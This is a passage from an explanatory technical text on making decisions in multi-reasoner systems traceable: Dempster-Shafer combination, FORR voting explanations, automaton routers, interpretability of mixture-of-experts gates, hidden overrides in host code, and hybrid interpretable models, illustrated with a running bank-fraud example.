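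If the bank trusts each source only 90 per cent, it can multiply the source's masses by 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on "A, B or C". Dempster's rule then gives 46.9 per cent each to A and C, 1.0 per cent to B, and leaves 5.3 per cent undecided. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to using such discounts as an improvised repair after a problem appears. The objection is fair if someone picks the discount after seeing the answer, but not if the bank measured each source's reliability beforehand.

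Another reply is that nobody should use the result without looking at K. *Infinite classes* accepts this but points out that there is no theory for deciding in advance which results to trust. K is also an imperfect warning sign, because it can be high even when the sources agree completely. If two sources both give a third of their mass to each of A, B and C, their K is 0.67.

Zadeh later conjectured that some evidence can't be combined. He based this on a model that explains the Dempster-Shafer theory in terms of relational databases, which he presented in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). Yen replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with a different relational model, in which the conjecture doesn't restrict Dempster's rule.

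Other researchers changed the rule. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several alternatives on a milder version of the example. With Zadeh's original numbers they give:

| Rule | A | B | C | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Smets | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 on "none of these" |
| Yager | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 on "A, B or C" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9801 on "A or C", 0.0099 each on "A or B" and "B or C" |
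| Simple average | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | none |

Each rule reflects a different interpretation of the conflict. Smets allows for an answer that nobody listed, Yager treats the conflict as ignorance, and Dubois and Prade assume that at least one doctor is right. The R Project's page gets the same result as Dubois and Prade by modelling the problem as a small network and keeping Dempster's rule. *DSmT* criticises a similar reply by the researcher Rolf Haenni for solving a modified example and leaving the original unsolved.

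For a patient, "meningitis or concussion" is the most useful of these results, because the doctors then know which two diagnoses to test for. An average hides the disagreement, because it would be the same if each doctor had considered the two equally likely.

Researchers are still proposing new rules. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) tests its method on Zadeh's example, where it gives about half the mass to each of the favoured diagnoses. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024) discusses another problem with Dempster's rule, which for some inputs gives the same result with or without one of two equally reliable sources. A reviewer who saw both sources in the trace would wrongly assume that both had influenced the answer.

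### FORR: advisors that decide, veto or vote

FORR (For the Right Reasons), an architecture by the computer scientist Susan Epstein, uses voting only when nothing better is available. Its components, the advisors, each represent one reason for or against an action. Epstein (1995), in *Collaboration and Interdependence among Limitedly Rational Agents*, describes three tiers, which later papers number from one to three:

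1. Advisors with reliable knowledge run in a fixed order. Each may choose an action or veto one. In the game-playing program Hoyle, one of them blocks an opponent's winning move.
2. If no action has won, specialised search procedures try to find a short sequence of moves. In the maze program Ariadne, one such procedure starts when the robot has been going around in a small area.
3. If that fails too, the remaining advisors rate the possible actions from 0 to 10, and the action with the highest total wins. The program breaks ties at random.

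Hoyle had 23 advisors, 16 of them in the voting tier, and learned to play 18 board games perfectly or as well as the best expert programs available to Epstein. It also learned to give more weight to voters that consistently agreed with an expert program, and less to those that contradicted the expert or did worse than random choice.

A decision in the first tier has one cause, which a reviewer can read directly. Epstein argued that people can understand votes too, because each advisor represents a reason they recognise, such as getting closer to the goal.

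### Explanations built from votes

Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *WHY*, turned this idea into a program that explains the decisions of a simulated robot in an office building. The voting tier made 84,920 of the robot's 107,902 decisions, or 79 per cent. For these, WHY calculates how strongly each advisor i favours action k compared with the other actions:

tᵢₖ = (cᵢₖ − c̄ᵢ) / σᵢ

Here cᵢₖ is the advisor's rating of the action, and c̄ᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of all the advisor's ratings for this decision. WHY mentions an advisor only if t is above 0.75 or is −0.75 or lower.

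The table shows an example from Korpan and colleagues with four advisors and four actions. The last two columns add what would have happened without each advisor and whether WHY mentions it:

| Advisor | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | t for a₄ | Winner without it | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 | a₃ | yes |
| Keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 | a₃ and a₄ tie | no |
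| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 | a₄ | no |
| Go somewhere new | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 | a₄ | yes |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | | | |

The robot chooses a₄, a long move forward. WHY explains that the robot wanted to get close to the target, although it didn't want to go somewhere it had already been. This is true, but it leaves out the advisor that keeps the robot away from obstacles. Without that advisor, the robot would have chosen randomly between a₃ and a₄. The explanation does include the advisor that prefers new places, even though removing that advisor would not have changed the choice.

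WHY can also report how sure the robot is, partly from a measure of agreement:

Gₖ = 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average rating of action k divided by 10

In the example, p is 0.55 and G is about 0.50, its maximum, so WHY reports conflicting reasons. But G depends only on the average rating, so four advisors that all rate an action at 5.5 produce the same G even though they agree exactly. Korpan and colleagues defined disagreement as a G above 0.45 and found it in 67 per cent of the votes. Any average rating between about 3.4 and 6.6 gives a G that high, so in some of these votes the advisors may have agreed on a middling rating.

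Each explanation took about 3 milliseconds to generate, and the explanations scored at an American sixth-grade reading level on a readability formula. Korpan and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking through thousands of decisions and called the wording ad hoc. They had not yet tested whether the explanations helped people.

### When the votes do not explain the decision

A list of the advisors' votes explains a decision well when the advisors represent different reasons, the weights are fixed and known, and removing a reason would change the result. If the advisors are correlated, the list makes the decision look better supported than it is. For example, two fraud classifiers trained on the same data would appear as two reasons to hold a transfer when there is only one.

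Correlation also makes learned weights hard to interpret. If two classifiers always give the same score, weights of 5 and 0 produce the same result as 2.5 and 2.5, or 8 and −3. With the last pair, a reviewer might conclude that a high score from the second classifier was evidence of honesty. Gondek and colleagues found that features that worked well individually could do poorly together because they overlapped, so they selected a smaller set for rare classes of question.

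Even without overlap, a fitted weight only describes what went together in the training data. Watson's low weight for categories summarized old clues reasonably well, but it was not evidence that Toronto is in the United States. Hoyle's weights likewise show which advisors had agreed with the expert program, including on any mistakes it made. If fraudsters change their methods, the bank's old weights will still show exactly how each score contributed to a decision, but the decision may be wrong.

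A vote can also choose an action that no advisor ranked first. Suppose the bank can release a transfer, phone the customer to confirm it, or block it. The classifier rates these options 0, 7 and 10, and the case library rates them 10, 7 and 0. Phoning wins with a total of 14 points, against 10 for each of the others. The bank would be giving a false explanation if it told the customer that the classifier had recommended phoning her, because the classifier rated blocking highest.

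WHY's usual method would give the customer no reason for the call. Both reasoners have a t of 0.26 for phoning, so it would mention neither. WHY works better when someone asks about a specific alternative, because it then compares each reasoner's t for the two actions and mentions any reasoner whose two values differ by more than 1. The bank could then tell the customer that it phoned her instead of releasing the money because of the classifier's fraud score, and instead of blocking the payment because of the similar legitimate transfer.

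## Finding out why a selector chose as it did

If the bank's system picks one reasoner instead of merging several answers, the trace may show that the classifier held the customer's transfer. The reviewer then needs to know why the system used the classifier and not the case library. If the selector is a small automaton, the reviewer can follow the choice step by step. But the gates inside a large language model make thousands of choices based on numbers that have no obvious meaning. In some systems, the real choice happens in code the trace doesn't cover.

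### A router that a person can follow

*Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a router built for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer that can run only a small language model. It sorts questions into four categories. Arithmetic goes to a calculator program, algebra to an equation solver, and logic to a rule engine that derives new facts from the given ones. Only word problems go to the language model, Phi-4-mini, so the system combines three symbolic reasoners with a statistical one.

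The router first replaces each word or symbol with one of 12 token classes: commands, numbers, variables, operators, brackets, names, properties such as "green", rule words such as "if", question markers, units, final punctuation, and narrative words (ordinary running text). It then reduces each run of narrative words to a single token and cuts the sequence off after 15 tokens. For example, "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number.

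A finite automaton for each category then processes the sequence. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. It starts in a fixed state, moves once per token, and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. A simplified automaton for arithmetic would process the question like this:

| Token | Class | State afterwards | Accepting state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | no |
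| calculate | command | 1 | no |
| 4 | number | 2 | no |
| + | operator | 3 | no |
| 3 | number | 4 | yes |

The router tries logic first, then algebra, arithmetic and word problems, and picks the first category whose automaton accepts. If the logic and algebra automata reject "calculate 4 + 3", the question goes to the calculator, which returns 7. If no automaton accepts a question, it goes to the language model.

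A reviewer can repeat this by hand and work out what would have changed the choice. For example, "Calculate 4" would have ended in state 2, so the arithmetic automaton would have rejected it.

### How L* learns the automaton

An algorithm can learn the states, so nobody has to write them by hand. Sadhu and colleagues used L*, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a sequence belongs to the category. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample.

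For arithmetic, it works like this:

1. L* asks about short sequences. "Calculate" and "calculate 4" are not arithmetic questions, but "calculate 4 + 3" is.
2. It groups beginnings into states. Two beginnings share a state if they get the same verdicts with every ending tried so far. "Calculate 4" and "calculate 4 +" need different states, because adding "3" makes an arithmetic question only out of the second.
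3. It continues until every state has a known successor for each of the 12 classes, and until beginnings that share a state still do so after any further token.
4. It builds the automaton and makes an equivalence query. If there is a counterexample, L* adds it and all its beginnings to its records and continues from step 1.

If every answer is right, L* finds the smallest automaton that describes the category exactly. Here the answers came from imperfect sources. Phi-4-mini answered the membership queries about real questions, and a substitute based on simple features answered those about sequences L* generated that matched no actual text. The researchers answered equivalence queries by checking the automaton against 40 labelled questions, so it counted as correct once it agreed with those 40.

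This limits what a reviewer can learn from the automaton. The reviewer can see that a sequence ended in an accepting state, but that state may exist only because Phi-4-mini gave a wrong answer during training. To find such a mistake, the reviewer would need the record of the queries as well as the finished automaton.

### Results on 100 questions

Sadhu and colleagues tested the router on 100 new questions, 25 from each category. They compared it with a tool-calling agent, in which Phi-4-mini itself chose among the same solvers, and with Program-of-Thought, in which the model writes a short program for each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

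| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router, 512 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Learned router, 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Program-of-Thought | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Tool-calling agent | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

The router chose the intended reasoner for all 100 questions. The difference between 78.0 and 98.3 per cent comes entirely from the word problems, where the language model could write up to 30 tokens in one version and 512 in the other. The agent's 58.7 per cent is a fairer comparison with the 78.0, but that gap reflects both the choice of solver and the agent's need to write a valid instruction for it, which it often failed to do on algebra.

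The learned router routed every question correctly, but so did the hand-written patterns that the researchers had used earlier, a simple feature-based classifier, and a version of L* that never used the language model. The researchers replaced the patterns because an unusual phrasing could make them fail. The test contained no rephrased questions, though, so it can't show whether the learned router handles them any better.

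The questions were probably too easy to tell apart. The logic questions all came from one dataset and the word problems from another, and the dataset determined which category counted as correct. A router could do well by recognising each dataset's style. The sample is also small. A router that sends 3 per cent of such questions to the wrong reasoner would still have about a 5 per cent chance of routing all 100 correctly.

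A readable automaton can still be a bad selector. RPNI, an algorithm that learns only from labelled examples, produced automata that a reviewer could follow just as easily, but they misrouted 14 of the 100 questions, including nine of the 25 word problems.

### What the token classes leave out

The router is easy to follow partly because it uses only the classes of a question's first 15 tokens. It treats "Calculate 4 + 3" and "calculate 9 × 8" the same, which does no harm because both belong with the calculator. But text after the 15th token has no effect on which reasoner it chooses, and in a long word problem the actual question may come after that point.

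The path through the automaton contains no sign of the missing words, so a useful trace would include the original question and the sequence of classes alongside the states. It would also need to record what happened after the routing, because the system passes a question to the language model if the calculator can't process it. The answer to an arithmetic question may then come from Phi-4-mini even though the automaton chose the calculator.

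The bank could use a similar router for the events in a customer's online session. The sequence "login, new payee, transfer" might go to the case library, and "login, new password, new payee, transfer" to the classifier. A reviewer would see at once that the new password had changed the router's choice. But if the event classes don't distinguish a familiar phone from an unknown one, the router can't treat their logins differently, and its explanation won't show that this distinction is missing.

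### Gates inside language models

Many large language models contain their own selectors. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each token to a few of them. The experts and the gate are trained together as parts of one network, and no expert can answer a question alone, so the experts are not reasoners. Studies of these models can show how easily people can interpret a trained gate, but not how well a gate would choose between rules, past cases and a classifier.

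A typical gate works as follows. The token arrives as a list of numbers x, and each expert i has its own list of weights wᵢ:

sᵢ = wᵢ · x

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest gᵢ

The score sᵢ measures how well the token fits the weights. The second formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The layer's result y is a weighted sum of the outputs Eᵢ(x) of the chosen experts. For example, four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 have shares of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. If k is 2, the gate runs only the first two experts. Some models then rescale those two shares so that they add up to 1.

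Each selection takes only simple arithmetic, but there are many selections. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 mixture-of-experts layers and picks four of 32 experts in each, which makes 96 selections per token and 19,200 for a 200-token answer. A program can log every one of them. The log would show, for example, that expert 17 had the highest score, but not what expert 17 does.

### Describing experts with RouterInterp

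Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, developed a method for describing in words when a gate selects an expert:

1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks x down into features. There are 131,072 of them for each gpt-oss-20b layer examined, but only a small number are active for any token. Many match something a person would recognise, such as the names of spices.
2. For each expert, the researchers estimate how much each feature raises the margin mᵢ = sᵢ − tᵢ, where tᵢ is the score the expert has to beat to be selected. They keep the 45 features that contribute most when the gate selects that expert, compared with when it doesn't.
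3. For each feature, they collect passages in which the feature is active and the gate chose the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the gate did not.
4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, turns these examples into a description.

To test a description, they gave it to another language model together with 100 new passages. In 15 of these, the gate had sent at least one token to the expert. The model had to find those 15. The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of flagged passages that are right, with recall R, the share of the 15 that the model finds:

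F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every passage | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp is clearly better than a list of tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, one version had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. For a typical expert, the model would flag about 20 of the 100 passages, about ten of them correctly, and miss about five that it should have flagged. That is accurate enough to give a researcher a rough idea of an expert, but not to explain a particular choice to an auditor.

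Some information is probably lost in the wording. When Lasy and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict the gate's choices directly from the features, it reached an F1 of 0.73 on one layer of gpt-oss-20b. The tests aren't quite comparable, because the classifier made a prediction for each token rather than for a whole passage.

To check the scoring, they also had two people and the scoring model each judge 150 examples. The people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time and with the model 86 per cent of the time. This supports the scores, but the researchers did not test whether the descriptions help anyone notice a bad choice.

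### Why one label is not enough

The main obstacle is that most experts don't have a single subject. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert had only one subject, all 20 of its features would fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Random features would fall into about 16.6, so the experts are more coherent than chance but far from specialised. For example, one expert was active both for instructions to a C compiler and for herbs and spices.

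Using one expert for both compilers and spices may be efficient, because texts about compilers rarely mention spices and the expert can handle both without confusing them. Training also pushes the gate to spread tokens evenly, which can split a subject among several experts. The label "the spice expert" is therefore misleading to a reviewer, even if the expert does process spices.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic. They gave each expert a one-sentence label, and most labels had an F1 above 0.8. They concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

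Much of the difference comes from the test. Half of the passages Herbst and colleagues used were positive examples, so flagging every passage would have scored 0.67 instead of 0.26. These examples also came from passages where the expert had an especially strong effect. When Lasy and colleagues ran the same labelling method through their own test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, slightly worse there than the list of tokens.

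The two studies also address different questions. Herbst and colleagues studied what an expert does when it matters most, and they point out that a gate may select an expert that then contributes almost nothing. Their labels are useful for that purpose. When they wrote new test sentences for 30 experts, each expert usually ranked among the strongest contributors to the predicted word on its own sentences, and the gate did not select it for 80 per cent of the sentences written for other experts. But to explain why a gate selected an expert, a reviewer needs a description of every case in which the gate selected it, including those in which the expert did little.

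### Routing by similarity to anchors

Another approach is to design the gate so that its scores are easier to interpret. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, gave each expert an anchor aᵢ, a learned point in the same space as the tokens. The score depends on the angle between the token and the anchor:

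rᵢ = τ × cos(x, aᵢ)

The number τ controls how strongly the gate favours the closest anchor. A reviewer can read each choice as "this token was most similar to that anchor". The table shows some choices for the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews":

| Token | Expert's weight | Tokens typical of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0.95 | film, Qu, movie |
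| released | 0.89 | recorded, released, built |
| December | 0.74 | August, September, July |
| 1995 | 0.56 | Tri, cost, red |
| positive | 0.81 | is, Bell, Mah |

The first three choices make sense to a reader. The last two have equally exact similarity scores, but "positive" has no obvious connection to "Bell" and "Mah". Three language models classed between 44 and 54 per cent of the experts in these networks as syntactic, meaning that they dealt with things like punctuation, word endings and function words. They classed only 18 to 37 per cent as specialists in a topic.

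Anchors didn't make the experts more specialised either. With the same training, ordinary gates produced groups of similar quality and predicted text about as well. Ternovtsii and Bilak therefore see the ability to inspect the scores as the only advantage of anchors. That advantage is modest, because an ordinary score wᵢ · x is the same cosine multiplied by the lengths of wᵢ and x. The length of x is the same for every expert, so a reviewer of an ordinary gate can compare the angles by dividing each score by the length of wᵢ. Ternovtsii and Bilak's models were also small, with four layers, and were trained mostly on Wikipedia.

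Forcing a gate to use human categories may reduce performance. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a small model to reproduce sketches of five kinds of object. A gate that formed its own groups worked best with seven experts, with an error of 15.7, compared with 16.6 for a gate that had to follow the five labels. The two extra experts may account for part of the difference.

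### Readable signals and good choices

Meaningful information that a reviewer can read from a gate may not be the reason for the model's answer. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) had nine mixture-of-experts models judge whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. In the eight models for which they had recordings, a simple classifier could often predict from the gate scores whether the step was correct, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88. This result alone does not show that the gates pass this information on to the rest of the model.

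To test this, Du and colleagues kept the text the same and replaced the gate scores with scores recorded on another solution. Replacing them in all layers changed the judgement in every model. If the gates had passed on information about whether a step was correct, scores from a wrong step should have shifted the judgement further towards "incorrect" than scores from a right step. They found a clear difference of this kind in only one of the nine models. When they instead replaced the model's main internal state in a single layer, they found it in eight, so the test could detect the effect. A reviewer could use the gate scores to find wrong steps, but would usually be mistaken to cite them as the reason for the model's verdict.

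An explained choice can also be a poor one. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the experts a gate chose with 32 other combinations of the same size, scoring each by the probability it gave to the next token of a correct solution. On most tokens the choice hardly mattered. On the 7 per cent where the alternatives did badly on average, the gate's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8 per cent of the time, while a random pick would be the best 3 per cent of the time. The chosen experts gave the right token an average probability of 40 per cent, and the best combination gave it 61 per cent.

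Part of that gap comes from hindsight, because the researchers identified the best combination after seeing the right token, as with the oracles used to measure the errors of learned selectors. But a gate with useful information about these tokens should at least have beaten chance. Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training, which calculates the error only for the experts that ran, so the gate never learns what the others would have produced. Similarly, a bank that logs only the answer of the reasoner it chose could use its records to explain every choice, but not to find out whether another reasoner would have been right.

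### Choices outside the trace

All these methods assume that the selector named in the record made the choice. Handschuh and colleagues describe two design faults that make this assumption false. Both can pass a review because they look like sound engineering.

One is the silent rule override described earlier, in which ordinary code rewrote a language model's verdicts. The example comes from a comparison system built for a hackathon. The model judged people's answers, and a function in the host code, which connected the model to the rules, could change its replies in three ways:

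| Reply from the model | What the rules could receive |
|---|---|
| yes | "no", if a text pattern classed the answer as vague |
| unclear | "yes" or "no", depending on the pattern |
| none, because the model was unreachable | "yes" |

The change in the first row can only make the outcome stricter. The last row is the most dangerous, because it turns a technical failure into approval. The conclusion then follows correctly from the rules and a false "yes", so a reviewer who checks the derivation will find no error. In effect, the function was a second, hidden selector that could replace the language model with a text pattern or a fixed answer.

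This would mislead a reviewer even if the bank's selector were perfectly readable. Suppose the policy is to use the classifier when no rule applies, but the classifier is offline and the host code enters a fraud score of 0.00. The trace would list an empty result from the rule engine, a score of 0.00 and a release. The reviewer would conclude that the bank had followed its policy and that the classifier had found the transfer harmless, although the classifier had never run.

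Handschuh and colleagues recommend passing the model's original reply to the rules and writing any correction as a rule, so that it appears in the derivation. They do not allow the code to translate even a reply of "ja" where the program expects "yes", because that would be guessing. The program has to ask again and keep both replies. This requires an extra call, but it prevents a series of harmless-looking corrections from turning into decisions. They also require a failed call to remain distinct from an "unclear" verdict and from a logical "unknown".

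A reviewer can look for overrides by comparing the model's original replies with the verdicts the rules used. This works only if the system stores each reply before any code changes it. The hackathon system rewrote replies before storing them, so a reviewer would have had to read the code, or disconnect the model in a test and see what the system recorded. Handschuh and colleagues give examples of these faults but no figures on how common they are.

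The other fault, the decorative check, leaves something in the trace that played no part in the decision. For example, a program may test whether a model's quotation occurs in a document and store the result, although no rule uses it. Someone who reads "quotation found: true" in the record could easily mistake it for a reason for the decision. A validation is also decorative if the action goes ahead even when the validation fails.

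Handschuh and colleagues suggest drawing a diagram of which rules use which values and looking for results that no rule uses. A tester can also change the result of a check and run the case again. This works only if the check should be decisive in that case, because a transfer that the classifier holds anyway will stay on hold whatever the other checks return. If, according to the record, the bank released a transfer only because it resembled a legitimate one, the tester could lower the similarity score from 0.81 to 0.10. If the bank still releases the money, the recorded score is not the reason.

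## Explanations when only some cases reach a readable model

When a neural gate chooses a component, people struggle to recover the reason. A hybrid interpretable model avoids this problem by making the choice with a linear formula or a short set of rules learned from data. This readable model answers the cases it covers and sends the rest to a black box, a model people cannot follow from input to output. A reviewer can see that a case went to the black box because the readable model did not cover it. Division by Competence is similar, but people write the rules, and a person rather than a black box decides the remaining cases.

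*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) compares the design to a hospital where a nurse or junior doctor diagnoses patients with textbook symptoms and experienced doctors see the rest. In a model trained on heart-disease records, one rule predicts heart disease for anyone under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178. A cardiologist could object that many healthy young people reach that rate during exercise. If a black box had learned the same pattern, the cardiologist would probably never have noticed it.

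### How Hybrid Rule Sets works

Wang's method, Hybrid Rule Sets, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a transfer is fraudulent. It treats each new case like this:

1. If any positive rule applies, the answer is yes.
2. Otherwise, if any negative rule applies, the answer is no.
3. If no rule applies, the black box answers.

Software learns the rules as follows:

1. Take a trained black box and record its answer to every training case. The method needs no other information about the black box, so its owner can keep the design secret.
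2. List candidate rules that cover enough cases to be useful.
3. Start with no rules, so that the black box answers everything.
4. Make one small change. About a third of the time, remove a rule to simplify the set. In another third, add a rule to cover more cases. Otherwise, add or remove a rule to correct a mistake.
5. Keep the change if it improves the score. Occasionally keep a change for the worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck, but do this less often as the search goes on.
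6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times and use the best set found.

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, define the score, which should be as low as possible, as:

score = error rate + α₁ × number of conditions − α₂ × share of cases covered

The conditions are the individual tests within the rules, such as "age under 35". Wang's original version counted whole rules instead. Someone has to choose the weights α₁ and α₂. If α₂ is 0.1, covering another 10 per cent of cases is worth one percentage point of accuracy.

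Wang and Lin also built a version with a linear formula, which adds up weighted features of a case. A total above an upper threshold means yes, a total below a lower threshold means no, and cases in between go to the black box.

### A ten-case example

Suppose the bank has ten past transfers and three candidate rules:

- **A:** If the customer has paid this payee before, the transfer is legitimate.
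- **B:** If the payee is new and the customer's password changed that day, the transfer is fraudulent.
- **C:** If the payee is new, the transfer is legitimate.

The table shows what happens if the bank uses A and B:

| Transfer | Payee | Password changed | Truth | Black box | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | known | no | legitimate | legitimate | A: legitimate |
| 4 | known | no | legitimate | fraud | A: legitimate |
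| 5 | known | no | fraud | fraud | A: legitimate |
| 6 | new | yes | fraud | fraud | B: fraud |
| 7 | new | yes | fraud | legitimate | B: fraud |
| 8 | new | no | fraud | fraud | none |
| 9 | new | no | legitimate | legitimate | none |
| 10 | new | no | fraud | legitimate | none |

The black box alone gets transfers 4, 7 and 10 wrong. The rules correct 4 and 7 but introduce a new mistake on 5, so the hybrid gets eight of the ten right. With α₁ = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.1, the scores are:

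| Rules used | Share covered | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 3 | 0.30 + 0 − 0 = 0.30 |
| B | 20% | 2 | 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.20 |
| A and B | 70% | 2 | 0.20 + 0.03 − 0.07 = 0.16 |
| A, B and C | 100% | 3 | 0.30 + 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.24 |

A and B together have the best score, and the four combinations missing from the table are all worse. But the result depends on the weights. If the bank set α₂ to 0, the method would choose B alone and explain only two of the ten decisions. At 0.5, it would choose all three rules and stop using the black box.

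### The accuracy-transparency curve

In research on these models, transparency means the share of cases that the readable model answers. With rules A and B, the bank's system has a transparency of 70 per cent.

Researchers plot accuracy against transparency, the share of cases the readable model handles. The curve runs from the black box alone on the left to the readable model alone on the right. In the example, accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent by the time the rules cover a fifth of transfers, stays level until they cover 70 per cent of transfers, and then falls back to 70 per cent when they cover all of them.

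Curves for real data vary. The table gives results from Wang and Lin and from Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*:

| Study | Prediction | How much the rules could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin | income above $50,000, from census data | about 50% with almost no loss of accuracy |
| Wang and Lin | delinquency among young people exposed to violence | 80%, with 90.6% accuracy compared with 90.4% for the black box |
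| Wang and Lin | whether a driver accepts a coupon | accuracy fell steadily as coverage rose |
| Wang and Lin | whether police frisk someone they have stopped | accuracy fell steadily as coverage rose |
| Ferry and colleagues | income, from the same census data | about 70% with no loss |
| Ferry and colleagues | employment | about 70% with no loss |
| Ferry and colleagues | reoffending within two years | accuracy rose at first, above that of the black box |

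Ferry and colleagues used a more exhaustive search, which may be why their rules could cover more of the census data. They also let the user set a minimum transparency, whereas Hybrid Rule Sets offers only the weight α₂. On the census data, coverage jumped from zero to about 50 per cent at one point as this weight increased. The same weight can also give very different coverage when the search starts from a different random number, so if a bank retrained such a model, many customers could lose their explanations even though nobody had changed the settings.

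### When a hybrid beats both of its parts

A hybrid is more accurate than its black box if the rules do better than the black box on the cases they cover. It is more accurate than a fully readable model if the black box does better than that model on the other cases. Both conditions hold in the ten-case example. On the seven covered transfers, the rules are right six times and the black box five times. On the other three, the black box is right twice and rule C is right once.

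A simple rule can beat a complex model because the complex model may overfit, meaning that it learns accidental details of its training data. Ferry and colleagues analyse this with a bound on the probability that a hybrid makes no mistakes in training but has a true error rate above ε. Apart from two corrections that matter only when transparency is close to 0 or 1, the bound is:

H_c × ((1 − t)e^(−ε) + t)^M + H_s × (te^(−ε) + 1 − t)^M

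Here t is the transparency and M is the number of training cases. H_c and H_s are the numbers of models that the black box and the readable part could have learned, and H_c is much larger. As t rises, the first term grows because fewer cases are left to train the black box, while the second term shrinks. The sum is lowest at an intermediate transparency, which Ferry and colleagues call a sweet spot. A more complex black box moves the sweet spot towards lower transparency, and more training data moves it towards higher transparency.

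The theory assumes that an error-free hybrid exists and that the learner already knows which cases the readable part should answer. When the rules cover no cases, the bound is above 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative there and can't be used to prove that a hybrid beats the black box alone. Ferry and colleagues advise experimenting to find the best share of cases for the rules to cover.

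On COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida, a hybrid with three rules covered 42.7 per cent of defendants and was 68.1 per cent accurate, better than its black box alone. The improvement appeared mainly when the researchers learned the rules first and then trained the black box on all the cases, giving extra weight to those the rules didn't cover.

### The cases left to the black box

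If the bank used rules A and B, neither would cover the customer's transfer of 4,200 euros, assuming she hadn't changed her password that day. The bank could tell her that no rule applied because the payee was new and she hadn't changed her password. That would explain why the classifier made the decision instead of a rule, but not why it gave her transfer a fraud score of 0.72.

The uncovered cases also tend to be the difficult ones. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, measured the errors of a hybrid that uses a small decision tree in place of rules:

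| Prediction | Error where the tree answers | Error where the black box answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| High demand for rental bikes | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Wine quality | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Risk of a home-equity borrower | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 31.6% | 36.2% |

Suppose the tree answers 800 of 1,000 website checks and the black box answers 200. At the phishing error rates, the tree would make about 5 mistakes and the black box about 24. Transparency would be 80 per cent, but about four fifths of the wrong answers would have no readable reason.

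Any model might do badly on those cases, but Heile and colleagues think overfitting is part of the problem. A black box can look very accurate on some training cases because it has learned their accidental details. A small tree can't match that accuracy, so training assigns those cases to the black box, which then does badly on new cases of the same kind.

Their remedy is to use several trees in a row. Each tree answers some cases and passes the rest on, and the black box answers whatever the last tree leaves. After each tree, they retrain the black box with more weight on the remaining cases and those close to them. This design came within two percentage points of XGBoost, a strong black box, on all 25 datasets, with its own black box answering about 40 per cent of cases. Earlier hybrids could do this only by leaving most cases to the black box.

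The share of cases that the readable model covers can also differ between outcomes. In one of Wang and Lin's census models, two rules cover 71.6 per cent of people, and both predict an income below $50,000. Every prediction of a higher income therefore comes from the black box. Similarly, a bank whose rules only release transfers could explain 80 per cent of its decisions but none of its holds, even though the customers whose money it holds are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

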